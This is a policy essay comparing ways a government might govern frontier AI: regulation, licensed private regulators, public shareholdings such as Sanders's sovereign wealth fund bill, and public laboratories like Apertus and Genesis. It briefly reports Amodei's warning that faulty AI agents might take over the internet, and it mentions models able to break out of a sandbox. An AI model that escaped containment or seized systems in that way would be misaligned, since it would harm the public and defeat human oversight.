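The Institute for Progress, a think tank, is more hesitant about new powers. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help develop the means to "pace" automated AI research. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, written for the institute, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) examined this request. They found good evidence that AI is taking over more of the research, but much less evidence about how much this will speed up progress or how dangerous it will be.

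They therefore looked for measures that a government would not regret if the danger proved small, and they set five criteria:

- A measure should target only activities that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
- It should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up.
- It should cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research turns out not to be a problem.
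- It should not systematically disadvantage the more cautious companies and countries.
- It should not create a new regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse, for example by concentrating power in a few companies.

Their 23 recommendations cover transparency, the government's own expertise, risk management, technology for verifying agreements, resilience to attacks, the American lead over China, and diplomacy. They want Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year and to make companies disclose how they manage the risks of automated research. They urge companies to share more of the science behind their models voluntarily, but do not want the law to force companies to publish it. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, their summary of the report, cites the FRONTIER Act, a bill of July 2026 that would require incident reports within 72 hours.

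Under their conditional version of pacing, the government would decide in advance which kinds of automated research are likely to be dangerous and at what threshold. A company that crossed the threshold would have incentives to move computing power and staff into safety work or new uses for existing models.

None of the 23 recommendations would let an agency block a model. They would mainly improve the state's knowledge, so Congress would have better evidence if it later needed a stricter law. Some would also have the state help build things, including hardware for testing verification methods and a data centre designed to let others verify its use. A government that leaves frontier models to companies may still need technical facilities and people who can run them.

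### Private regulators

Dean Ball, a policy researcher, wants private organisations to do most of the regulating. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that a legislature set up a commission to license private regulators that can show technical skill and independence from the industry. The commission would include officials such as the director of NIST, along with people from outside government whom Congress and the president appoint. Ball wants several regulators to compete on cost and method, and each would write its own safety and security standards.

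An AI developer could then choose a regulator or go without one. If it chose one, the regulator would check its practices, certify it and audit it once a year.

In return, the certified developer would be protected from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. Under American tort law, people who suffer injury or loss can sue whoever wrongfully caused it. If a criminal used an AI model to defraud thousands of people, a court might find the developer negligent and make it pay. Certification would prevent such claims against the developer, though the victims could still sue the criminal. Ball compares AI to the telephone network, whose operators do not compensate victims of phone fraud. He fears that without this protection, judges and juries with no expertise would write the first real AI standards, one case at a time.

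The protection would not cover reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent behaviour, or breaches of other laws, such as civil rights and consumer protection laws. A developer would also stay liable for harm from its own use of a model, so a certificate would not have shielded OpenAI from a lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in. Ball would let legislators weaken the protection for very large harms, such as damage above $500 million.

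The private regulator could withdraw a developer's certificate, and the commission could withdraw the regulator's licence, which would remove the protection from every developer under that regulator. Ball intends this to stop companies from choosing the most lenient regulator, since one client's disaster would expose all the others to lawsuits. But a commission may hesitate to impose a penalty that falls on careful companies too. The plan also depends on developers wanting the protection, because a reckless company could stay outside, risk the lawsuits and release what it liked.

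*Frontier AI Framework* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, reverses Ball's order. The government would set binding standards and use its own examiners to check compliance. Private verifiers could help only once their market was robust enough to resist capture, and the government would keep the final decision. Anthropic also rejects Ball's bargain, holding that compliance should not bring immunity from lawsuits. Yet Amodei would accept private testers if the government authorised and inspected them, and Ball credits a similar idea to Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The two camps are thus closer on who might do the testing than on whether a developer may refuse it.

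Ball also criticizes the status quo, complaining in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* that the United States relies mainly on faith in the laboratories and has no safety or security standards for frontier models.

### Thierer's argument against government control

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute argued in June 2026 that government control would replace experimentation with official decisions about which technologies deserve support. In his view, companies would court politicians instead of customers, the United States would lose the private investment and competition that put it ahead, and officials would gain influence over what AI models tell the public. He notes that the Trump administration used its special share in US Steel to keep an unprofitable Illinois plant open. An official with similar influence over an AI company could press it to change its models' answers.

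Some of Thierer's other evidence is about agencies that regulate companies they do not own. The economist Alfred Kahn wrote in 1971 that a commission responsible for an industry comes to identify the public interest with that of the existing companies. Kahn later ran the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American air routes and fares, and concluded that the only effective cure was to abolish it. Thierer also criticises the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission for threatening broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war. This evidence therefore counts against letting the government block models, as Amodei proposes, as well as against a public laboratory.

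Thierer would rely on broad taxes and on laws that apply to everyone. Dickinson (2026) supports that preference in *Law Proofing the Future*, arguing that new technologies since the printing press have provoked wonder, then fear, then special laws that protect established firms. General laws punish people who misuse AI, but Ball replies that such laws put little pressure on the developer. If criminals used AI agents to commit 10,000 frauds in a day, the police would have to pursue each one, while the company that could have prevented them all might owe nothing.

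### The arguments they share

Supporters of strong rules and supporters of a narrow state role both think that a government should not regulate an industry in which it competes. A government that owned a laboratory would have its own money and reputation at stake when it decided whether the laboratory's model was safe. It might also be tempted to regulate private competitors more strictly. The best reply is to give the two jobs to separate bodies, as the United States does with nuclear technology. That helps, but both bodies may still answer to the same president. Kahn's observation also shows that a regulator can favour a company that the government does not own.

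Private competition gives outsiders another source of information. In September 2026 Amodei publicly cited OpenAI's accident in arguing for a slowdown, and warned that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of AI agents with similar faults might take over the entire internet. Rivals can also copy one another's good practices. Amodei asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and he reports that those companies then take much more interest in those practices. A national monopoly would have no domestic rivals to criticize or copy it. However, competitors can discuss only what they have found out, and companies that share a weakness have a reason to keep quiet about it. The argument is also much stronger against a single national project than against one public laboratory among several private ones.

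A private company can also take the state to court, as Anthropic did over the Trump administration's restrictions on its products. Parameter's *Anthropic CEO warns AI threatens global security like nuclear arms* reports that the challenge was under way while the company was asking for federal regulation. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, argues that neither companies nor governments can safely have full control of highly capable AI, and that both need checks. Opponents can reply that companies sue to protect their own interests, and that a lawsuit may delay a sound safety order. Citizens and legislators can challenge a public laboratory too, although secrecy would make that harder if the laboratory did military work.

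Another objection is that the government would be too slow. Jeremy Nighohossian, an economist at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, predicts in the Washington Examiner's *The government has no business in AI* (2026) that a government model would be obsolete before it was finished. Nighohossian cites the failed launch of Healthcare.gov, the American health insurance website, and the tax agency's ageing software. Politicians would fight over where to put the data centres, and the government would have to bid for engineers against some of the richest companies in history. Defenders of public development can answer that a contractor could run the laboratory outside normal civil service rules, and that the Manhattan Project moved quickly. Those who want AI to advance more carefully may not mind a slow laboratory, but it would do little for security if private companies stayed ahead of it.

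The most serious objection to a state that only regulates is that the regulator cannot keep up with companies that know more and pay more. Ball argues against a central agency on these grounds, saying that governments adopt new technology late, regulators tend to defer to companies on technical questions, and Congress may not provide enough money. Ball notes that the bureau that enforces American controls on chip exports lacked funds and relied on outdated computer systems, despite support from both parties. Fist and colleagues want $84 million a year for CAISI, which is less than a tenth of the AI research spending that would alone meet Anthropic's threshold for a company.

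An inspector does not need to be able to build a frontier model, however. The law can make the company run the tests, show its evidence and let outsiders see what its staff see. There are also few companies to watch. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier laboratories and thinks that government assessments could be quicker and more independent than those from a new private industry of assessors. Ball concedes that the American and British AI safety institutes had, by most accounts, hired able people despite government pay scales.

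A state developer would suffer more from the same shortage, because it would need many more of these specialists, as well as computing power for their work. Supporters of public development can reply that good researchers would rather build models than inspect them, and that people who had built models would make better inspectors. That is plausible, but a government could give some public researchers practical experience without running a laboratory at the frontier.

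### The nirvana fallacy

Many of these arguments compare one side's actual record with the other side's promise. The economist Harold Demsetz called this the "nirvana" approach in 1969. Another economist, Kenneth Arrow, had argued that private companies invest too little in research because it is risky, so government or some other body outside the market should fund it. Demsetz replied that a flaw in the market does not show that a government would do better, and that the government has to be examined as well.

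In *Nirvana AI Governance*, Zhang (2025) applies Demsetz's list of three mistakes to AI policy. One is to think the grass is always greener elsewhere. People see that companies chase profit and conclude that officials should license or audit them, without asking whether officials have the knowledge to do it well. Another is to expect a free lunch by ignoring a rule's drawbacks. Zhang's example is a Chinese rule with a standard so strict that chatbots would refuse ordinary requests. The last is to design policy for people who behave better than real people do.

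Leader's 2023 proposal concluded from the turmoil in OpenAI's boardroom that the state should take the lead, but a government laboratory could have power struggles too. Similarly, anyone who cites the July break-ins as a reason for public ownership has to explain why public employees would have set up the tests more carefully.

The critics of government also do poorly on the same test. Zhang claims that companies under enough market pressure will voluntarily keep making their systems safer. But Amodei, who runs one of those companies, thinks commercial pressure can drive a race to the bottom. Thierer compares the real Civil Aeronautics Board with a market in which thousands of entrepreneurs compete, but only a handful of companies can afford to train a frontier model. Ball compares a real, underfunded agency with private regulators that do not yet exist and may have to hire from the industry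 they oversee.

Supporters of strong rules can also make an unfair comparison, between an AI agency with the experience and money of an aviation regulator and a badly run public laboratory. In a fair comparison, both would have the same Congress, president and shortage of specialists. If Congress would not pay for enough inspectors, it is unlikely to pay for a frontier laboratory. A president who could use a public laboratory for private ends might also misuse the agency that decides which companies may release their models.

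## The case for public stakes and public models alongside regulation

Some people want the state both to regulate private AI developers and to own computers, a model or shares in the companies. They hope that ownership would give the state a better understanding of the industry, and more ways to influence it, than regulation alone would.

### Public AI as a security policy

In *The National Security Case for Public AI*, law professor Sitaraman and former White House official Pascal respond to a 2024 article in which Altman said the world must choose between AI led by the United States and its allies and AI led by authoritarian states. They dispute the conclusion people often draw from this choice, that any restraint on the leading American companies helps China. They agree that the United States must stay at the cutting edge, but they think relying on a few dominant companies to keep it there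 is risky.

They propose a public option, meaning a publicly run service alongside private ones, such as a state university. The government would build data centres, run its own cloud computing service, train models on it and prepare public data for national security and other public uses. They would combine this with utility-style regulation of the private companies that supply chips, computing power and models. Utility rules typically require a dominant company to serve its customers on equal terms. Such a rule might stop a cloud company that trains its own models from refusing computing power to a rival laboratory.

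Rules of this kind limit market power but do little for security, because a company could treat every customer equally and still guard its weights badly. The plan would also need testing and security rules like those Amodei proposes. The public option is more useful here. Sitaraman and Pascal want the government to be at the cutting edge of safety research, and with its own models and computers it could do much of that research without a company's permission.

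A public laboratory would let the state know how one model was made and direct what its developers did next, but it would not let the state stop the laboratory's competitors.

The United States has made a small start with the National AI Research Resource, a pilot that gives researchers computing power and data. Sitaraman and Pascal consider it too small and not truly public. Governments have gone further with Apertus in Switzerland and the Genesis Mission, a US Energy Department programme to build AI for science.

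### Builders as buyers and inspectors

Sitaraman and Pascal care as much about the government's staff as about its machines. The federal government has hired contractors to do its technical work for many years. They think this has made it dependent on consulting firms that charge high rates for work of uneven quality, and has left it with fewer employees who can tell good work from bad. If the government hired its own AI specialists, they would build systems for public use. They could also evaluate private companies' offerings, so the government would be less likely to overpay or to buy something that did not work.

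Experience training models would also help officials inspect AI companies, because they would know which records a training run produces, what a safeguard costs and how a developer can make a test result look better than it is. Officials without that experience may have to accept the company's word on these points.

Both sides of the debate use the failed launch of Healthcare.gov as evidence. The economist Nighohossian cites it to show that the government cannot build technology, while Sitaraman and Pascal cite it to show what happens when the government pays others to build. Both readings can be true, since an agency that lacks technical staff will probably manage its contractors badly. But the critics doubt that a government can hire good staff.

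A public team that trains a mid-sized model will learn a great deal about data, training and testing, but less about dangers that appear only in the most capable models, such as the ability to break out of a sandbox. The state would still need access to the companies' own systems to study those dangers.

### The American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act

Owning shares would give the government more direct influence over those companies. The Trump administration has arranged for the government to take stakes in more than two dozen firms, in industries from rare earths to energy, with very little public debate. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, regret the lack of debate but defend public ownership in principle, noting that European governments own parts of companies such as Volkswagen and Renault. They care most about whether the public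 will have any say in how a handful of AI companies change work and public life.

Senator Bernie Sanders wants to give the public that say through the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a bill he introduced in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026. It would apply to any company with gross receipts above $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI computing hardware, advanced robotics or AI models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. That would include chipmakers and data centre operators that have never trained a frontier model. Reason's *Bernie Sanders proposes AI tax to give everyone $1,000 a month* (2026) notes that a threshold based on receipts also catches companies that make no profit. The threshold leaves a security gap, however, because a laboratory could train a very dangerous model, sell nothing and stay outside the law.

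Each company would pay a tax in newly issued stock, leaving the state with half of the company. *An End to AI Competition?*, a critical analysis from the centre-right think tank American Action Forum, gives the example of a company with 100 shares, which would have to create 100 more and give them all to the Treasury. (If it created only 50, the state would own 50 out of 150, or a third.) An investor who had owned 10% of the company would then own 5%. Sanders calls this a one-time tax, but whenever the company issued more shares, for instance to pay its staff, it would owe the Treasury an equal number.

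The state would receive half of every class of share. Founders often keep a special class with extra votes, so the state could otherwise own half of a company and still lose every vote.

Companies with other lines of business would have 90 days to separate their AI business from the rest, and the two could not share directors. That is very little time to divide a company like Google, which has put AI into most of its products.

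LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* cites a 1929 case in which the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells, which the state used to reseed the oyster beds. The case helps show that a tax need not be paid in cash. But owning a company's oyster shells gives a state no control over the company, so a court might well treat a tax that takes half the votes in a company differently.

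A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the shares. The president would have to appoint the members from lists drawn up in Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. The Senate majority leader would supply the lists for four seats: the chair, a representative of labour, an expert on AI and a representative of public safety or national security. The House speaker would supply the lists for the vice-chair, an expert in managing large funds and an expert in privacy.

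*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes these as bipartisan lists. Under the bill, though, both people who write the lists would normally lead the majority party in their chamber. Leading members of the minority would have a right to be consulted on five of the seats, and no party could hold more than four. Commissioners would serve for five years, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. They could not own shares in the companies, or take a job with one for five years after leaving.

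The bill went to the Senate Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress.

### What half the votes could do

Sanders told reporters that the public needs "the ability to stand up and say no", and half the votes would provide it. The commission could defeat any proposal that needed a majority vote. To pass one of its own, it would need at least one other shareholder to vote with it or not vote at all. In a large company some shareholders never vote, so half the shares would often give the commission control.

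However, shareholders rarely vote on the decisions that matter most for security. Managers decide when to start a training run, who can copy the weights and when a model is ready for release. The commission could influence these decisions only through the directors it had enough votes to elect. These directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even at the expense of profit, and other shareholders could not sue them for doing so.

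Directors can question managers and replace a chief executive, so the state would learn more than an ordinary shareholder does, but it still might not learn much about daily security work. Boards meet periodically and rely on what managers tell them, and managers can be slow to find out themselves, as Anthropic's were. The bill does not require any of the commission's directors to understand AI security, and it does not rank public safety above the other four goals. A director could reasonably spend most of their time on jobs, which were Sanders's main example of what the commission might protect.

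The bill does better on accountability. The commission would publish its votes at least quarterly and a report on its boardroom work every year. The report would leave out confidential company information, so voters would see how the commission voted on a safety question but might not see the evidence behind the vote.

If the state owned half of every large AI company, it could in theory slow all of them at once, so that no careful company lost ground to a reckless one. It could not do this by owning only one. But the bill forbids the commission to vote in a way that coordinates the competitive conduct of rival companies. If the commission voted for the same six-month delay at OpenAI and Anthropic, either company's other shareholders could argue that it had broken this rule. American Action Forum worries instead that directors with identical instructions will coordinate anyway and that nobody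 will be able to prove it. Federal law generally bars one person from sitting on the boards of two competitors for this reason. The bill's restriction is evidently meant to protect competition, but it may rule out the most useful way to improve security with so large a stake.

Sanders supports regulation as well as public ownership. In September 2026 he and Casar proposed the ban on superintelligence, along with a pause on the most advanced development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval before deploying an advanced system, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), and some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. This second bill would give the state clear power to stop a model, including one from a laboratory with no sales.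 If both bills passed, the shares would mainly add income and insight into board decisions.

### Small stakes

The Trump administration and OpenAI have discussed something much smaller. NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants* reports that Altman had occasionally raised the idea with senior officials since the start of Trump's second term. Axios' *Trump* (2026) reports that by June 2026 stakes of 1 to 5% were under discussion, and that Trump said such an arrangement would make the American public "partners" in the AI revolution. Officials disagreed about who should hold the shares. Mueller (2026), in *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put them into Trump Accounts, investment accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund. Microsoft and Meta were unenthusiastic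 about the idea.

News emerged in July that OpenAI might give the government 5% of the company. SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI* values that stake at nearly $43 billion. Altman wanted every large American developer to contribute the same share to a public fund, though none of the others had agreed. In *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, Hill and Menke estimate that 5% of six leading companies would be worth about $800 billion, which they consider far too little to repair the government's finances.

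Public accounts of these talks do not specify whether the shares would carry votes. The government's stake of nearly 10% in Intel is one guide. Thubron (2026), in *US government could take a stake in OpenAI*, notes that this stake is passive and came without board seats. If the AI stakes followed that pattern, the public would receive an income, but the state would gain no formal power to know about, stop or direct what the companies do. Voting rights would change little, because a shareholder with 5% cannot block a proposal alone.

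The golden share in US Steel, by contrast, lets the government veto plant closures and some other decisions without owning any of the company's equity. A golden share in an AI company could carry a veto over moving model weights abroad, for example. That veto would do more for security than a passive stake worth $43 billion.

A small stake might even weaken control. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) points out that the government would gain a financial interest in whether OpenAI could release its models. The offer became public days after Washington delayed the company's GPT-5.6 (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6*). Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic may be looking for insurance against regulation, among other things.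 The suspicion fits OpenAI better, since Thubron reports that Anthropic took no part in the talks about handing over shares.

In autumn 2026, Canada's government agreed to invest up to 1.6 billion Canadian dollars in Cohere, an AI developer based in Toronto. In BetaKit's *Cohere deal won’t be last time feds take stake in Canadian tech*, the country's AI minister, Evan Solomon, says the investment provides "a seat at the table to control and build this technology". The government has not disclosed what percentage it will own. HeadTopics' *Canada Invests Up to $1.6 Billion in Cohere AI, Gains Ownership Stake* gives the company's valuation as $36 billion, which would make the stake less than 5%. Cohere's known commitments concern jobs, investment and keeping its headquarters in Canada. It may have accepted security conditions too, but BetaKit's *Finance Minister calls Cohere the “poster child”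 for government investment* reports complaints that the terms are opaque, so Canadians cannot tell what the stake allows their government to do.

### Open Global Investment

The philosopher Nick Bostrom would spread ownership of AGI companies much more widely and keep governments from taking them over. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes that one or more private corporations develop AGI and that people and governments worldwide buy their shares. Even strategic rivals such as China could invest, perhaps with a 20% cap for any one country. Bostrom thinks a rival that shares in the profits and the votes has less reason to race or to sabotage the project. Powerful investors everywhere would also have a personal interest in defending the company's property rights, which rest on laws and habits much older than any new AI institution.

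The host government, probably the United States, would still regulate. It could block a product, make the company vet its staff against espionage, or halt work on more advanced models until they met its safety standards. It would promise not to nationalise the company or impose punitive taxes on it, and a tax of half the company's stock is the kind of measure Bostrom wants governments to renounce. To make the promise harder to break, the company might place some of its data centres in other countries, whose governments could seize them as a last resort if the host government broke it.

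Bostrom argues that this would be fairer than an American national project, and supports the claim with the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same, to nearly 1, when one person has everything. Americans are about 4.2% of the world's population, so if they shared a national project equally and everyone else had nothing, the coefficient would be about 0.96. For worldwide ownership of stocks, Bostrom estimates 0.90 to 0.92, which is still extremely unequal but slightly less so.

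That comparison works better for money than for control, because the proposal allows share classes with different voting rights. In Bostrom's illustration, anyone could buy class A shares with one vote each, while founders might hold class C shares with 1,000 votes each. If the founders held 1% of all shares as class C and the public held the rest as class A, the founders would have about 91% of the votes. Bostrom would like votes to be widely spread. Even then, people would have votes in proportion to their wealth, and Bostrom accepts that residents of poor countries would have very little influence, though probably more than they would have in an American government project.

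Under this model, the host state's power to know about AI development and to stop it would come almost entirely from regulation rather than from the shares. The state could direct research only through incentives such as subsidies. It would answer to its voters for its own actions, but the company would answer mainly to shareholders, most of whom could not vote in the host country's elections.

The promise and the regulation are also in some tension. A safety order that halted a company's main product for a year could cost investors as much as a punitive tax, and they might use the same legal protections to fight it. Spreading data centres across several countries would give thieves more places to attack, which is presumably why Bostrom recommends it only as far as security allows. Still, the model is closer to current practice than most of its rivals. Bostrom noted in 2025 that the industry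 already resembled it, and in November 2026 Anthropic sold shares to the public in what the Associated Press called the biggest such offering ever.

### Norway's limit and other objections

Some critics object to any state shareholding. The American Action Forum expects companies to use the government's directors to lobby for barriers against new competitors. It also expects suppliers to seek favor with the White House instead of improving their products. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, shares the common doubt that a government can neutrally regulate companies in which it owns shares.

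DeHaven also objects to the precedents that Sanders cites, chiefly the funds in Norway and Alaska. In Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, DeHaven explains that those funds hold revenue from natural resources that the governments already owned or controlled, whereas private investors paid for the AI companies. Sanders's bill, however, treats AI as a public resource, on the grounds that its value comes from humanity's books, art, code and conversations. That is a reasonable argument for a payment, although it seems to entitle all of humanity to one, not just Americans. It is a weaker argument for votes, because contributing to a model's training data doesn't show that a person is able to oversee its security.

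The fund might not be able to pay the promised $1,000 a year. Sanders's office values the fund at $7 trillion, and 5% of that is $350 billion, or roughly $1,000 for each American. But the fund could not sell its shares, so the money would have to come from company dividends, and Sanders acknowledges that many AI firms do not yet make a profit. If Congress promised the payments, it would have a reason to want the companies to become profitable quickly.

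Norway's example is also a poor fit for what Sanders wants the fund to do. The Norwegian fund may hold no more than 10% of the voting shares in any one listed company, which spreads its risk and keeps it from running the companies it invests in. Sanders's fund would hold 50% of every company it covered, all in a single industry, so that it could overrule their managers. When Norway wants control of a company, it keeps the shares outside the fund, as with its two-thirds stake in the oil producer Equinor. An American government could likewise put small passive stakes in a savings fund and give any veto over AI models to a separate body with the staff to use it.

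## Whether a state can build at the frontier

A public laboratory gives a government little control over frontier AI if its models lag far behind the best private ones. The government would decide what its own models could do and who could use them. But companies would still be the first to build models with dangerous new abilities, and the government would have to regulate those models, as states without a laboratory do. Supporters of public development therefore need to show that a state could reach the frontier and stay there.

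### Money, chips and power

Governments used to own some of the best AI supercomputers. In January 2019 the one with the highest power capacity was Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, with 13 megawatts. By 2025 xAI's Colossus was using 280 megawatts, according to *AI Supercomputers* by Epoch AI, a research group. The group estimates that the private sector's share of the world's AI computing capacity rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. Public capacity also grew, by 1.8 times a year, but private capacity grew by 2.7 times.

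Epoch AI gets these figures by collecting reports on individual supercomputers, adding up the calculations per second that each could perform in theory, and sorting the machines by owner. When an owner has not disclosed its chips, Epoch AI often estimates their number from the site's electricity supply. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the paper behind the estimates, warns that theoretical performance is an imperfect guide to usefulness in large training runs, and that the Chinese data have limitations. Such errors could move the shares by some percentage points but would hardly reverse the trend. A separate Epoch AI count, which tracks who acquires chips, found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025.

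Owning chips is different from using them to build frontier models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives tentative estimates of the computing power the leading developers had available, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, reports that Switzerland's public supercomputer, Alps, has 11,000 Nvidia GH200 chips. Each GH200 is roughly equal to one H100.

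| Developer or machine | H100 equivalents, end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | just under 2 million |
| OpenAI | about 1.7 million |
| Anthropic | probably over 1 million |
| xAI | 600,000 to 700,000 |
| Alps | about 11,000 |

These machines are expensive to use. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, about two-thirds of it on training, research and internal use, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* puts the five big chip owners' capital spending for the year at more than $700 billion, much of it for AI.

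The United States could afford to compete with any one laboratory. An Apollo-sized programme of the kind Chessen and Martell favour, at about $100 billion a year, would cover OpenAI's 2026 computing bill twice. Time is a harder problem. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and a big data centre takes perhaps two years to build. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued, the record would grow about tenfold in the two years a government would need to build a centre matching today's largest. The government could get chips sooner by putting its orders ahead of everyone else's, but that would slow the private developers.

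Computing power alone does not put a developer at the frontier. xAI has agreed to rent all of its first Colossus data centre to Anthropic. Anthropic's cloud bill in 2025 was a little over 40% of OpenAI's, yet its model led OpenAI's in Artificial Analysis' November 2026 ranking. Meta is the most encouraging case for a latecomer. Its AI division was struggling in mid-2026, but by late November its models were among the top ten in blind user votes. But Meta already owned about a tenth of the world's AI computing power when it decided to catch up, and it offered top researchers enormous pay.

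### Apertus

The Swiss model Apertus is a good example of what a small, rich country can build from scratch. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) describe training two versions, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, each on 15 trillion tokens (words and parts of words), using up to 4,096 chips at a time. The report credits about 100 people, including advisers and a core team of 17.

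A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations for each weight and each token. For the larger version:

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

That is below the 10²⁵ operations at which a model starts to count as advanced under both Anthropic's proposed framework and Sanders's bill. By this measure, Apertus was already too small to be a frontier model when it came out in September 2025. It also worked only with text, while leading commercial models could handle images. Hernández-Cano and colleagues claim the best results among fully open models of its size, and on some tests it beat models whose developers publish the weights but not the data. They do not present it as a rival to the best commercial systems.

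They were not trying to build one either. According to *Buy versus Build an LLM*, the arrival of Alps prompted the decision to build, and the aims were national control over AI, openness and respect for the owners of data. The team used only openly available data and removed material from websites that had opted out of AI training, including material collected before they opted out. The training text covered 1,811 languages, and about 40% of it was not in English. The team published the weights, the training code, the scripts for preparing the data and intermediate versions of the model, so outsiders can check almost every step.

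Apertus therefore does very well on one part of control. The Swiss public can find out how its universities made the model, which Americans cannot do with models from OpenAI or Anthropic. But Apertus gives the Swiss government no control over those companies, and even Apertus depended on foreign firms for more than chips. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) credits engineers from Nvidia and the computer maker HPE with "instrumental" help.

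### The Genesis Mission

The American Genesis Mission has far more money, but its purpose is scientific research. President Trump launched it in November 2025, and officials compare it to the Manhattan Project. It connects AI to the supercomputers, data and experimental equipment at the Energy Department's national laboratories, and aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within ten years.

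Nuclear News' *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* (2026) reports a White House figure of $5 billion in federal commitments. MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects* puts the funding available to research teams at $293 million. At the rate Anthropic was spending on computing in the first half of 2026, the $293 million would have lasted about six days and the full $5 billion about 100 days.

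In July 2026 the U.S. Department of Energy chose 278 Genesis Mission projects from more than 5,000 applications. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofit organisations four, according to the department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). Selection only starts a negotiation, and the department can still withdraw. First-phase grants are $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months, and the next phase's are $6 million to $15 million over three years, according to Klein's *DOE Launches $293 Million Genesis Mission for National Science Challenges* (2026). The biggest award is $60 million for Prometheus, a project led by Idaho National Laboratory that uses AI to halve the time and operating cost of nuclear reactors. Huxiu's *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026) reports that the director of Oak Ridge expects only about one in ten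 first-phase projects to continue, and that some scientists worry nine months is too short for basic research.

The researchers will depend heavily on companies, which supply advanced AI models and software for their shared platform. According to Huxiu, Microsoft has promised $40 million in cloud computing and AI credits and $20 million of engineering help, and IBM has promised $50 million of access to its quantum computers. In total, partners have promised more than $800 million. The U.S. Department of Energy's *News from the Department of Energy* reports that the department has released some models with open weights and that Japan has joined in a $1 billion partnership.

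Genesis should make the government better at using AI, but the government has not used Genesis to build a model that competes with those it buys. If a supplier withdrew a model, as Anthropic had to do with Fable 5 in June, scientists who relied on it would have to wait or find another.

### China's division of labour

Even in China, where the government has much more power over industry than any democratic government, the models nearest the frontier come from companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. Chinese public bodies also train models. In 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed institute, released one of the largest models then in existence, and the state-owned operator China Telecom has trained models too.

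The Chinese state influences those companies through money, computing power and rules. Since 2023 it has required providers of many public chatbots to pass a security assessment and register their models. Its spending is hard to measure. Brookings cites Stanford HAI's estimate that private investors put $12.4 billion into Chinese AI in 2025, against nearly $286 billion in the United States, but the Chinese figure leaves out much of the state-directed money. State funds also hold shares in many firms, so the line between public and private is less clear than in the United States.

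China's example suggests that a government can direct an AI industry without training the best models in its own laboratories. But it is a poor guide for democracies, because a Chinese company has little hope of defeating the government in court. Chinese officials can therefore rely on informal pressure where a democratic government would need a law or a contract.

### Taking over an existing company

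The United States could avoid starting from nothing by taking over a company already at the frontier. It would immediately have the weights, the training methods and an experienced staff, but it might not own the computers. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent theirs from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so the government would take over rental contracts. Google and Meta own most of their chips, but they also use them for advertising, cloud customers and other business, which would make their AI laboratories hard to separate from the rest of the company.

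The contracts would close the gap in computing at a very high price. MarketWatch estimated that Anthropic's arrangements could involve up to $807 billion, a total that mixes firm commitments with spending that may never happen. Reuters, using an earlier confidential document, reported at least $518 billion over a decade, about 80% of which Anthropic would owe whether or not it used the capacity. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) warns that the two figures are not directly comparable. Tom's Hardware calculates that the five largest deals would cost an average of $103 billion a year once fully delivered, more than twice Anthropic's annualized mid-2026 revenue.

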